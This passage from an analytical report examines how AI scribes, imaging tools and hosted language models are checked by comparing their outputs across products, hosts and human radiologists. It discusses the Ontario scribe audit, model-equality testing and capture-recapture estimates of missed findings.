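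Human reviewers probably add more independence than another language model. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. That comparison favours people somewhat, because the reference answers came from the same group, and Kohli simulated the panels by drawing from everyone's pooled answers. People also share mistakes, as the students who wrote the missile programs did. A blurred scan may be as hard for a radiologist to read as it is for the software. Reviewers should record their own answer before they see the AI's, so that they can't simply copy its error.

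Giving the compared systems different evidence may be more effective than having different systems read the same evidence. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program to protect a nuclear reactor. Comparing the finished programs revealed seven faults, all caused by gaps and ambiguities in the specification. Two of the faults appeared in two programs. If a specification is wrong, every team that follows it correctly will make the same mistake. Bishop therefore suggests varying the protection itself, as in Canadian reactors where two different computer systems trigger separate shutdown mechanisms.

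If a cough hides part of a drug's name in a recording, two AI scribes that listen to it may both guess the same common drug. A prescription that the doctor typed separately doesn't depend on the recording, so it can contradict both notes. A physical measurement can be even more independent. Two tools that read the same chest X-ray may both miss a tumour behind the heart, while a CT scan can show it from another angle. Measurements can also be wrong, for instance when a laboratory mixes up two blood samples, but those errors are unrelated to how the software reads an image. Measurements also cost money and take time, and none can show whether a doctor discussed a drug's side effects.

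Sampling the agreements will detect seriously correlated errors fairly easily, whichever check an inspector chooses. With 25 shared errors among 899 agreements, a random sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. An inspector with white-box access can also use the probes' confidence to choose which agreements to check. When Gorbett and colleagues selected the 10% of jointly accepted claims for which the probes' confidence was lowest, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims.

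Sampling can't establish independence when even a very rare shared error would be unacceptable. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs. To show with 95% confidence that two systems share a fatal dosing error in fewer than one in 10 million prescriptions, an inspector would need to check about 30 million prescriptions and find no such error. A hospital would be better off with a safeguard that doesn't depend on either system being right, such as a pharmacy rule that blocks any dose above a fixed limit.

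## What has been found by giving several deployed systems the same task?

Clinicians in Ontario can buy an AI scribe from a list of vendors approved by the province's procurement agency, Supply Ontario. Before drawing up the list, the agency sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health judged whether the resulting notes were accurate and complete. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario later reviewed the evaluators' comments and found that all 20 approved products had made errors.

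| Error in the notes | Products, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Missed mental-health details in at least one test | 17 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Invented content | 9 |
| Missed some or all mental-health details across both tests | 6 |

Some notes included "no masses found", although nobody in the recordings had discussed masses. Others added a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests.

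These counts don't measure how often the products make errors in ordinary use. One recording may have contained an unusually confusing drug name, in which case 12 failures out of 20 would overstate how often scribes get the drug wrong in a clinic. Two recordings are also too few to show which products are reliable. A scribe that gets the drug wrong in 10% of consultations has an 81% chance of getting it right in both tests, so the eight products that recorded the right drug may not be much safer than the other 12.

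### How products with these errors won approval

The evaluators had already recorded the errors when the agency approved the products. The auditor examined the procurement and found that the errors had made so little difference because accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 points available, and a vendor needed 371 points to pass.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for approved vendors |
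|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 2% | 6 |
| All criteria | 530 | 100% | 405 |

No criterion at this stage had a minimum score. A vendor with no points for accuracy, bias controls or system security could still have scored 407.

The vendors also produced their notes offline and submitted them with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. The auditor did not report any cheating, but a vendor could have run each recording several times and submitted the best note. If a scribe gets a drug wrong half the time, five attempts give it a 97% chance of producing at least one note with the right drug. A live demonstration would have prevented vendors from choosing among several attempts.

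All 20 vendors declared that they had the necessary documents, but 11 supplied no outside audit report or certificate on their security, and five supplied no assessment of threats and privacy risks. Outside audit reports cover matters like access controls and encryption. They would have given the agency some independent evidence about how vendors protect recordings of patients, but would not have revealed a wrong drug in a scribe's notes. The agency asked vendors to describe their precautions against bias but did not ask for test results, such as how well a scribe handles different accents.

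Doctors who use AI scribes argued in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that this reliance on vendors' unverified claims was the audit's most significant finding. It is also the easiest problem to fix, because the agency already had clinicians who could recognise the errors.

### The agency's reply and the doctors' objections

Supply Ontario refused to give security, bias and accuracy more weight, saying the combined weight of its mandatory and technical criteria was appropriate. It agreed to set minimum thresholds, but linked them to security and privacy and did not mention accuracy. It also agreed to require bias test results, to "consider" live demonstrations, and to explore with vendors whether scribes could require doctors to confirm that they had reviewed a note.

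CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026) reports that Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, stressed that the errors arose in testing rather than real use and that doctors make the final decisions. But testing protects patients only if the results influence which products make the list, and all 20 made it despite these errors.

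Critics also objected that the products were old. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), the consultant Will Falk pointed out that the audit judged a 2024 procurement and did not comment on current use. He conceded that scribes "probably still do" invent things, but said every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. Henry Li, an emergency physician who helped develop a scribe, made a similar argument in Glauser's *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (2026).

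Models have improved so much since 2024 that many of the products have probably improved too. But a vendor may not have moved to a newer model, and a better language model can't recover a word that the speech recogniser got wrong. Playing the same two recordings to the current versions would be an easy way to check. According to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), the auditor plans to follow up after two and five years, which is slow for software that changes every few weeks.

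A later national programme, run by the non-profit Canada Health Infoway, did include live demonstrations in its vendor selection. The C.D. Howe Institute reports that the programme supports about 1.2 million patient encounters a month. If its AI scribes recorded the wrong drug in just one of every 1,000 encounters, doctors would have to catch about 1,200 such errors a month.

Doctors do catch errors. One geriatrician told Glauser that his scribe described a patient from Iran as coming from Iraq, and recorded that a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week did not drink. He corrected both errors immediately. Other doctors spell out drug names, or say both the brand name and the generic name, so that the scribe is less likely to transcribe them incorrectly.

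### When most products leave something out

A doctor reviewing a draft note can see a wrong drug on the page, but can catch a missing panic attack only by remembering that the patient mentioned it. An inspector who compares scribes with one another can also miss omissions. If a patient mentions panic attacks and 17 of 20 scribes leave them out, two scribes picked at random have a 72% chance of both omitting the attacks, and comparing their notes would not reveal the error. A majority vote among all 20 would be worse, because it would treat the three correct notes as mistaken.

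The auditor did not publish which details each product missed, so the real omissions may have overlapped less than this. But omissions are common enough for the problem to be realistic. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a 2025 comparison of six products for primary care, found omissions in the notes from all six, even though it rated those notes as good or excellent.

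Comparing AI scribes' notes works better for catching invented details, because two scribes with no obvious shared fault are unlikely to make up the same blood test. It is less reliable for drug names, which several scribes may mishear in the same way. An inspector with the recording does not have to rely on differences between the notes, because a detail that every scribe missed can still be heard.

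The recording also has to be a fair test. In a study for the US Veterans Health Administration, researchers played five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and to human clinicians, and raters scored the notes without knowing their source. According to NEJM Clinician, two visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks. HealthDay (2026) reported that the human notes scored higher in all five cases.

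The gap between people and AI scribes depended heavily on sound conditions. With background noise, people scored an average of 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes 20.3, according to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*. With masks, the scores were 42.2 and 34.8. A buyer who tested the products only in a quiet room would have missed their most important weakness. The researchers did not name the vendors, so a clinic cannot tell from the study which scribe handles noise best.

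Speakers also vary, so an inspector who uses only one reader per script could mistake one person's mumbling for a difference between the products. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* describes a test of two commercial scribes on 11 scripts, in which two different medical residents read each script to each product.

### Six products for planning radiotherapy

Before radiotherapy, hospital staff outline the tumour and nearby organs on a scan so that the beam can avoid healthy tissue. AI products can draw these outlines, and a hospital in Perth, Australia, wanted to buy one. *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* (Rusanov, Ebert and colleagues, 2025) describes how the hospital compared products from six vendors on scans from 59 of its own patients. Performance ranged "from poor to excellent".

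One of their measures was the Dice coefficient, which compares the AI's outline with a reference outline drawn by people:

Dice = 2 × shared volume ÷ (volume of the AI's outline + volume of the reference outline)

Two outlines of 50 millilitres each that share 40 millilitres score 0.8, and identical outlines score 1. For the prostate, the vendors' median scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.83. An earlier comparison by Doolan and colleagues found 0.85 to 0.91. Rusanov and colleagues attribute such differences to how people draw the reference outlines, including how far up and down the body they extend an organ's outline. A system can therefore score lower because the hospital draws outlines differently from the people who labelled the training data, although the system's outline may still need correcting at that hospital.

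The ranking within the hospital was more useful than the scores because every vendor's product was tested on the same patients and against the same reference outlines. Vendor A ranked first and vendor B fifth. The hospital bought A's product and used it for a year, then switched to B's when a change in Australian regulatory requirements made A's temporarily unavailable. Staff immediately had to make more corrections, and more serious ones. In one informal comparison, A scored 8 out of 10 and B scored 5. This evidence is only anecdotal, but it matches the ranking.

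Only three vendors in the comparison offered trial licences. The others processed the hospital's scans themselves and sent back the results, so the hospital could not watch their software at work. The Ontario tests had the same weakness. The products compared were also the versions available in March 2023, almost two years before the paper came out.

Some errors involved things the comparison did not measure. In one case, staff kept the AI's default name for a set of lymph nodes instead of using the hospital's standard name, and the treatment plan gave the nodes a lower dose than the doctor had prescribed. This could have happened even if the AI had outlined the nodes perfectly, so an inspector would have had to follow the case through to the treatment plan to find the error.

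### Why commercial fracture detectors scored lower

Reviews often compare products by combining separate studies, which is much weaker evidence than giving the products the same scans. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues, 2026) combines 44 studies of AI tools that look for broken bones. The pooled sensitivity, or share of patients with fractures that the tools found, was 77% for commercial products and 88% for non-commercial tools, which came mostly from research groups. Both kinds of tool had similar rates of false alarms.

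Husarek and colleagues suggest that commercial products may have scored lower than research tools because of the scans used to test them, rather than because they are worse tools. Every study of a commercial product used scans from outside the group that developed it, while many research tools were tested on scans from their developers' own hospitals. Across all the tools, sensitivity was 0.94 on such internal scans and 0.85 on external ones. That difference of 9 percentage points is almost as large as the 11-point gap between research tools and commercial products.

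The part of the body may also explain some of the gap. The pooled commercial results covered only three products, all of which look for spinal fractures. Tools had lower sensitivity for the spine (0.82) than for any other region. One of the three products is no longer sold.

Results for a single product also varied widely between studies. Four studies tested C-Spine, a commercial tool for detecting neck fractures, and its sensitivity ranged from 55% to 90%. If a hospital compares a rival's 80% in one study with C-Spine's 55% in another, the difference might be due to the patients or to how each study decided who had a fracture, rather than to the products. Running both products on the hospital's own scans would remove that uncertainty.

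### Earlier audits of faces and voices

Researchers used same-task comparisons to find errors in commercial AI well before hospitals did. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from six countries. The products were wrong on at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but on 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women, a difference that their overall accuracy had concealed.

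The first audit named the companies, and *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested their products again. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++ and from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. This suggests that being named made companies act, although two companies are a very small comparison group. The three named companies also knew which benchmark to improve on, so some of the gain might not carry over to other photographs.

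Speech recognition systems had a similar problem. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with Black and white Americans. All five did worse for Black speakers, getting 35% of their words wrong on average, compared with 19% for white speakers. Human transcripts served as the reference answers, as the recordings did in Ontario.

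### One model from several hosts

Two services can also give different answers when they supposedly run the same model. Zakynthinos, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence versus physician decision-making in acute heart failure*, gave four AI systems identical descriptions of 200 breathless patients. The researchers listed two of these systems, the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, as GPT-5.5 Instant. In deciding whether heart failure was the main diagnosis, the free version was correct in 77.0% of cases and the paid version in 86.5%.

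The difference was far larger when the systems named their three most likely diagnoses. Among the 100 patients without heart failure, the free version listed heart failure for 85 and the paid version for 30, a difference too large to be due to chance. The two versions may have had different standing instructions or allowed different amounts of reasoning, or one may have passed some questions to another model. A hospital that tested one version could not assume that the results applied to the other.

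Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so a dozen hosts may offer the same model. In August 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compared hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) republishes the results. On a set of hard mathematics questions, several hosts scored 93.3%, while Amazon scored 83.3% and Microsoft's Azure 80.0%. A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure had been running older software that ignored the setting for how much the model should reason. The comparison exposed a fault that Azure's customers would probably have blamed on the model.

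Hosts can also cut costs deliberately by quantising a model, which means storing each weight with fewer digits. The model then needs less memory but may become less accurate. A dishonest host could substitute a smaller model.

### Testing whether two services run the same model

To check which model a service runs, an inspector has to compare how often each service gives each answer rather than compare single answers, because even one model's answers vary between attempts. Asking the service is unreliable, because the host can tell the model what to answer.

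Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a test for this in *Model Equality Testing*. The inspector sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar the answers are:

distance = (average match between two trusted answers) + (average match between two of the service's answers) − 2 × (average match between a trusted answer and one of the service's)

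For long answers, the match counts the positions at which two texts are identical. For one-word answers, it is 1 if the answers are the same and 0 otherwise. For example, if the trusted model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, two of its answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. If the service answers "yes" 50% of the time, the probability is 0.50 for two of its answers, and also for one answer from each system. The distance is then 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50, or 0.08. It would be zero if both systems answered "yes" equally often.

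With a limited number of answers, chance alone will produce some distance between two services. To allow for this, the inspector can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance, repeating this thousands of times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the random ones, the services probably differ.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of the weights Meta had released. Quantisation, a hidden instruction or a software fault can all change the answers, and the test can't identify the cause, so a difference doesn't prove that a host cheated. The test also requires a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Outsiders don't have one for a closed model such as Claude, but they could compare the developer's own service with a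 cloud company's, or today's answers with last month's.

A host that substitutes another model only some of the time is much harder to catch. If it does so for one request in five, the difference in the frequency of each answer shrinks to a fifth and the distance shrinks to a twenty-fifth, from 0.08 to 0.0032 in the example. The inspector would then need roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the substitution.

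Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that tests based on text alone have difficulty detecting occasional substitution and quantised models. Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to its words works better, but many services don't reveal them. The paper also discusses secure hardware, which could certify which model is running but would require the host's cooperation.

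Few customers send the same prompt dozens of times, so a host might also recognise the test and give the inspector the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that avoids this by sending each prompt to the service only once. The prompts can be ordinary questions, so the host has little reason to suspect a test. For each prompt, the inspector generates many answers with a trusted copy of the model, scores them along with the service's answer, and notes where the service's answer ranks. If the models are the same, the service's answers are equally likely to land at any rank. If they keep landing near the bottom, the service differs from the trusted copy.

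Because of substitution, some published findings about one well-known model may actually be about another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often to people in countries where the developer doesn't sell it. It identified 17 such services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. In tests of three of them, nearly half of the checks on the model's identity failed.

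### Three faults in serving Claude

A developer can also serve its own model badly without intending to. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware: Nvidia's graphics processors, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), it described three faults that had made Claude's answers worse during August and early September:

- From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change on 29 August, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour.
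- From 25 August, wrongly configured TPU servers sometimes chose words that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
- Also on 25 August, Anthropic changed how its software selects each token. This triggered a hidden bug in the compiler for TPUs, which sometimes discarded the most likely token.

Anthropic's own tests did not reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen errors. The complaints seemed inconsistent because the three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic said that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that customers use.

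An outsider could have found some of this by comparing the same model's answers across the services that offer it. The second and third faults did not affect customers who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, and the first affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's. At the end of August, Anthropic's own service could therefore have given noticeably worse answers than Amazon's to the same prompts.

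The inspector would have needed several accounts, because the routing tended to keep each user on the same type of server. One account might have received almost all bad answers while another received none. In early August, even a large test would probably have failed, because only 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server. At that rate, the distance measured in Gao and colleagues' test is less than one ten-thousandth of what it would be if all requests went to the wrong server. Searching English answers for stray Thai characters would have been a far better way to find the second fault, but only for an inspector who already knew to look for them.

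## What do hospitals find by checking AI image readings against radiologists' reports?

When a hospital uses AI to read scans, a radiologist has usually written a report on each scan too, so the two readings can be compared. In published comparisons, radiologists had usually missed a small number of real findings, while the AI had missed others and often raised many false alarms. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, found that manually comparing AI results with reports is fairly common, although ten participants were not monitoring their AI at all.

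### From scan to discrepancy

Brin, Gilat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography*, automated most of the comparison. They wanted to know how often radiologists overlook a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs, on CT scans meant to show the heart. The check had four steps:

1. An AI image reader from the company Aidoc examined 1,534 heart scans and flagged 27 for a possible clot.
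2. A text program, also from Aidoc, searched the radiologists' reports and found 10 that mentioned a clot.
3. The researchers matched the two sets of results. The AI had flagged all 10 of those scans, which left 17 discrepancies.
4. A radiologist with 20 years' experience and a trainee re-examined the 17 scans together, without knowing what the AI or the original radiologist had concluded.

They confirmed a clot in 12 of the 17. In two of the 12, the original radiologist had reported the clot and the text program had overlooked it. The radiologists had therefore missed 10 of the 22 known clots, and all 10 were in the smaller branches of the arteries. The text program recognised only 10 of the 12 reports that mentioned a clot, compared with 99.1% in an earlier validation. If the researchers had not reread the reports, they would have counted the program's two errors as the radiologists' errors.

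Radiologists do much better when they are looking for clots. Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, studied 3,316 patients whose doctors already suspected one. The AI and the report agreed that 633 patients had a clot and that 2,588 did not, and they disagreed on 95. Radiologists had missed 60 clots and the AI had missed 23. The radiologists had also reported 9 clots that were not there, compared with 2 for the AI. (These figures account for 94 of the 95 discrepancies.)

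The reviewers in that study could see both the report and the AI's output, which may have influenced them. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes an experiment in which second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion if it came from an AI than from a person. Hiding the source, as Brin and colleagues did, removes that influence.

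Even blinded experts can't always say for certain whether an AI finding is real. In *Worthwhile or Not*, a 2025 study of routine brain MRI scans, an AI flagged 63 possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery) that the original reports did not mention. The expert readers rated 14 as certain, 15 as likely and 34 as unlikely. A hospital could therefore count 14, 29 or 63 "missed aneurysms", depending on how much certainty it requires.

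### Estimating what both readers missed

Reviewing discrepancies cannot find a bleed that both the AI and the radiologist missed, but the bleeds that only one of them missed give a rough idea of how many both missed. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* (Kundisch, Hönning and colleagues, 2021) compared an Aidoc product with radiologists' reports on 4,946 emergency head scans from 18 German hospitals. A radiologist classified the reports by hand, which avoided errors from text-classification software. Neuroradiologists, who specialise in the brain, then reviewed the 162 discrepancies without knowing which conclusion came from the AI and which from the radiologist.

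| Bleeds | Radiologist reported it | Radiologist missed it |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged it | 205 | 29 |
| AI missed it | 33 | Unknown |

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can fill in the empty cell. Suppose there are *N* bleeds in total, the radiologist finds each with probability *r*, and the AI finds each with probability *a*, independently of the radiologist. The expected numbers are:

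- found by both = *N* × *r* × *a*
- found by the radiologist only = *N* × *r* × (1 − *a*)
- found by the AI only = *N* × (1 − *r*) × *a*
- missed by both = *N* × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *a*)

Multiplying the two "only" quantities and dividing by the number found by both gives the number missed by both:

missed by both = (radiologist only × AI only) ÷ found by both

For the German scans, this is 33 × 29 ÷ 205, or about 5. The total would then be 272 bleeds instead of the 267 the study counted.

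The estimate is too low if the two readers' errors are positively correlated, as they will be if some bleeds are hard for everyone to see. Suppose the readers err independently within each of two groups: 200 obvious bleeds, of which each reader finds 90%, and 40 faint ones, of which each finds half.

| | Found by both | Radiologist only | AI only | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 obvious bleeds | 162 | 18 | 18 | 2 |
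| 40 faint bleeds | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All 240 bleeds | 172 | 28 | 28 | 12 |

An inspector who knows only the first three totals would estimate that the AI and the radiologist both missed about 5 bleeds (28 × 28 ÷ 172), but the true number is 12. The formula assumes that the AI misses the same share of bleeds whether or not the radiologist found them. Here the AI misses 14% of the bleeds the radiologist found and 30% of those the radiologist missed, because a larger share of the bleeds the radiologist missed are faint.

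The German data show signs of this problem. Artefacts (distortions in the image) appeared in 11% of the scans on which the AI and the report agreed, 48% of the scans with bleeds that the AI missed, and 41% of those with bleeds that the radiologists missed, so both had trouble with the same kind of image. But most of the bleeds that radiologists missed were under 5 millimetres across, while the AI missed large and small ones about equally and had particular trouble just under the skull. Kundisch and colleagues called the chance of an error in an agreed case "vanishingly small", but they didn't re-read any agreed cases to check.

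A more recent study had more than two readers, so its results can be used to test the formula. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, ran three AI products on 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm hospital where a second radiologist routinely checks every scan. The on-call radiologist and Aidoc's product found 142 of the same bleeds. The radiologist found another 10 that Aidoc missed, and Aidoc found another 17 that the radiologist missed. The formula predicts that both missed about one other bleed, but they both missed at least seven. The second radiologist found five of these, and the other AI products found two.

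For one of the other products, whose maker asked to remain anonymous, the formula again predicts about one bleed missed by both, but the known number is 21. The known numbers are minimums, because nobody re-read the 3,517 scans that all five readers had called negative. If the formula underestimated the hidden bleeds in the German scans by the same factor as for Aidoc in Stockholm, those scans would contain about 27 instead of 5. This estimate is rough because it rests on seven bleeds at one hospital, but it is hard to call that number "vanishingly small".

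### Agreed cases that nobody re-reads

Kundisch and colleagues estimated that the AI had found 88% of the bleeds, or 234 of 267. If the AI and the radiologists had both missed another 27, the figure would be 80%. Brin and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 100% for their AI, but this means only that it flagged every clot that the text program found in a report. They acknowledged that not reviewing the negative cases might have inflated the figure.

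Statisticians have long warned against checking only the cases where two readings disagree. FDA's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* says the agency knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients whom a test correctly clears) from those cases alone. According to the guidance, a valid estimate requires an expert or test good enough to serve as the reference, and a check of at least some of the cases where the readings agree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, also reports that experts typically advise against relying on discrepancies alone.

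Discrepancies can still show which reader errs more often. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues pointed out that clots that both missed would not change their comparison of the AI with the radiologists. If both had missed another 20, the radiologists would have missed 80 and the AI 43, which is still a difference of 37. But the AI's sensitivity would fall from about 97% to 94%, which matters to a hospital that wants to know how many clots the AI will miss.

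*Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* describes a method that partly avoids the problem by combining reviewed discrepancies with other information in a statistical model. In one comparison of an updated model with an older one, experts reviewed only 307 of 4,302 cases, and the method estimated specificity at 87.5%, close to the 88.9% from a separate validation. The estimate was less certain, though, and depends on the other information being correct.

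The direct remedy is to re-read every scan, and a few hospitals have done so for a limited period. Zia, Fletcher and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software*, describe checks of both past and new scans at a trauma centre in Melbourne. They first used AI to search 2,916 past head scans for bleeds that the reports had not mentioned. The AI flagged 20 scans, and a neuroradiologist found that four of them showed bleeds the radiologists had missed. Two of those four patients had never had a follow-up scan, and the researchers used only those two cases to calculate the hospital's miss rate of about 1 in 1,400.

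A neuroradiologist then re-read 1,446 new scans in full and found that the AI had detected 180 bleeds and missed 30. An AI that misses one bleed in seven could easily have overlooked others in the first search, especially if they were as faint as the ones radiologists tend to miss. The radiologists' miss rate of 1 in 1,400 is therefore a minimum.

In *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment*, Endler, Ouaret and colleagues (2026) had experts re-read all 495 scans of patients treated for a stroke in Salzburg. Of 197 bleeds, the AI missed 8 and the radiologists missed 16 in their reports. The radiologists could see the AI's result while writing their reports, so capture-recapture would not be valid. Some of the missed bleeds were so subtle that the experts could confirm them only because the bleeds had grown or showed up on a later scan, so re-reading one image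 may not be enough to find every error in how it was read.

Few hospitals could re-read every scan permanently, but they can re-read a sample. *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program* (Babar, Selby and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company that reads about 85% of England's lung screening scans sends a random 5% of negative reports to another radiologist. Re-reading 5% of the 4,579 scans that the AI and the radiologist both called negative would have given the German hospitals a 23% chance of finding at least one missed bleed if there were 5, or a 75% chance if there were 27. A small sample would probably have distinguished a serious problem from a minor one, but it could not have measured the rate of missed bleeds precisely. The English company reads more than 40,000 scans a month, so its samples provide much better evidence.

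Sampling will become more important if hospitals let AI report normal X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, published in 2026, points out that discrepancy audits would then be impossible, because there would be no second reading to compare. It suggests having radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the AI called normal.

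The comparison can also gradually become less useful while radiologists are still involved. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 study at two NHS trusts, found that agreement between radiologists and AI rose over three months at one trust, possibly because the radiologists were relying more on automation.

### How many flags are worth reading?

For common and varied findings, comparing AI readings with radiologists' reports can produce far more flags than errors. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024) compared the two for 25,104 chest X-rays at two Dutch centres. The software flagged 20% of the X-rays at a general hospital and 25% at a cancer centre because it detected a finding that the report did not seem to mention.

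A radiologist employed by the software's vendor reviewed all 5,289 flags, spending about three seconds on each, and judged that 47 showed a clinically relevant finding that the report had missed. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of the 47. Most were possible lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer. The hospitals rejected three of the other 12 because the finding was already known and had not changed, which the vendor's radiologist could not have known without the patients' earlier scans. Nobody else checked the 5,242 flags that the vendor's radiologist dismissed, so the real number of missed findings may be higher.

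The share of correct flags also depends on the condition. In *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* (2023), Bhatia, Morlese and colleagues looked for six conditions in about 13,000 chest X-rays and CT scans at an NHS trust in the English Midlands.

| Condition | Flags | Confirmed as missed | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphysema (damaged air sacs) | 63 | 29 | 46% |
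| Widened aorta | 37 | 16 | 43% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 52 | 6 | 12% |
| Lung nodules | 109 | 10 | 9% |
| Rib fractures | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 33 | 0 | 0% |

Many of the false flags came from errors in processing the radiologists' reports. In 65 of the 109 nodule cases, the text program had failed to recognise the radiologist's wording, such as "lesion" or "metastases". A hospital could remove many of these flags by adding synonyms to the program or having radiologists use standard terms. Bhatia and colleagues concluded that their radiologists missed far less than the 3% to 5% expected from earlier work. However, the makers had set the image software to catch only about half of all nodules, rib fractures and cases of emphysema to limit false alarms. The radiologists may therefore have missed at least twice as many of these as the study found.

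How a hospital defines a discrepancy can affect the results more than either reader's accuracy does. Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, counted any difference in the number, size, type or location of nodules, and found at least one in 546 of 650 scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. The reviewing radiologist agreed with the original report in all but two of those scans. This is strong evidence against the AI's measurements, although the reviewer knew which findings came from the AI. Reviewing every such difference was an extremely inefficient way to find radiologists' mistakes.

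| Check | Discrepancies reviewed | Findings missed by radiologists | Reviews per missed finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected lung clots (Langius-Wiffen and colleagues) | 95 | 60 | 1.6 |
| Lung clots on heart scans (Brin and colleagues) | 17 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Brain bleeds, Melbourne (Zia and colleagues) | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Six chest conditions (Bhatia and colleagues) | 330 | 63 | 5 |
| Brain bleeds, Germany (Kundisch and colleagues) | 162 | 29 | 6 |
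| Chest X-rays (Topff and colleagues) | 5,289 | 35 | 151 |
| Lung nodules (Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues) | 546 | At most 2 | At least 273 |

The checks that needed the fewest reviews per missed finding each tested for one well-defined condition. Even 151 reviews per missed finding may be worthwhile if each takes three seconds, since together they would take a radiologist less than eight minutes. They would be a poor use of time if each flagged case needed a full re-reading.

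A hospital that doesn't review disagreements between the AI and its radiologists cannot tell the AI's false alarms from diagnoses the radiologists missed. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, ran an AI on new X-rays in a Taiwanese emergency department and hid its results from the doctors to keep the two readings independent. The AI and the radiologists' reports both found rib fractures in 431 cases. The AI missed 148 cases that radiologists had reported and flagged another 1,357 that they had not. The study treated the reports as correct, so it counted only 24% of the AI's flags as right. But radiologists often miss rib fractures on X-rays, and CT scans confirmed some of the AI's extra findings. The researchers checked only 11 disagreements against CT and chose them as illustrations,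 so the study does not show how many of the 1,357 patients had a broken rib.

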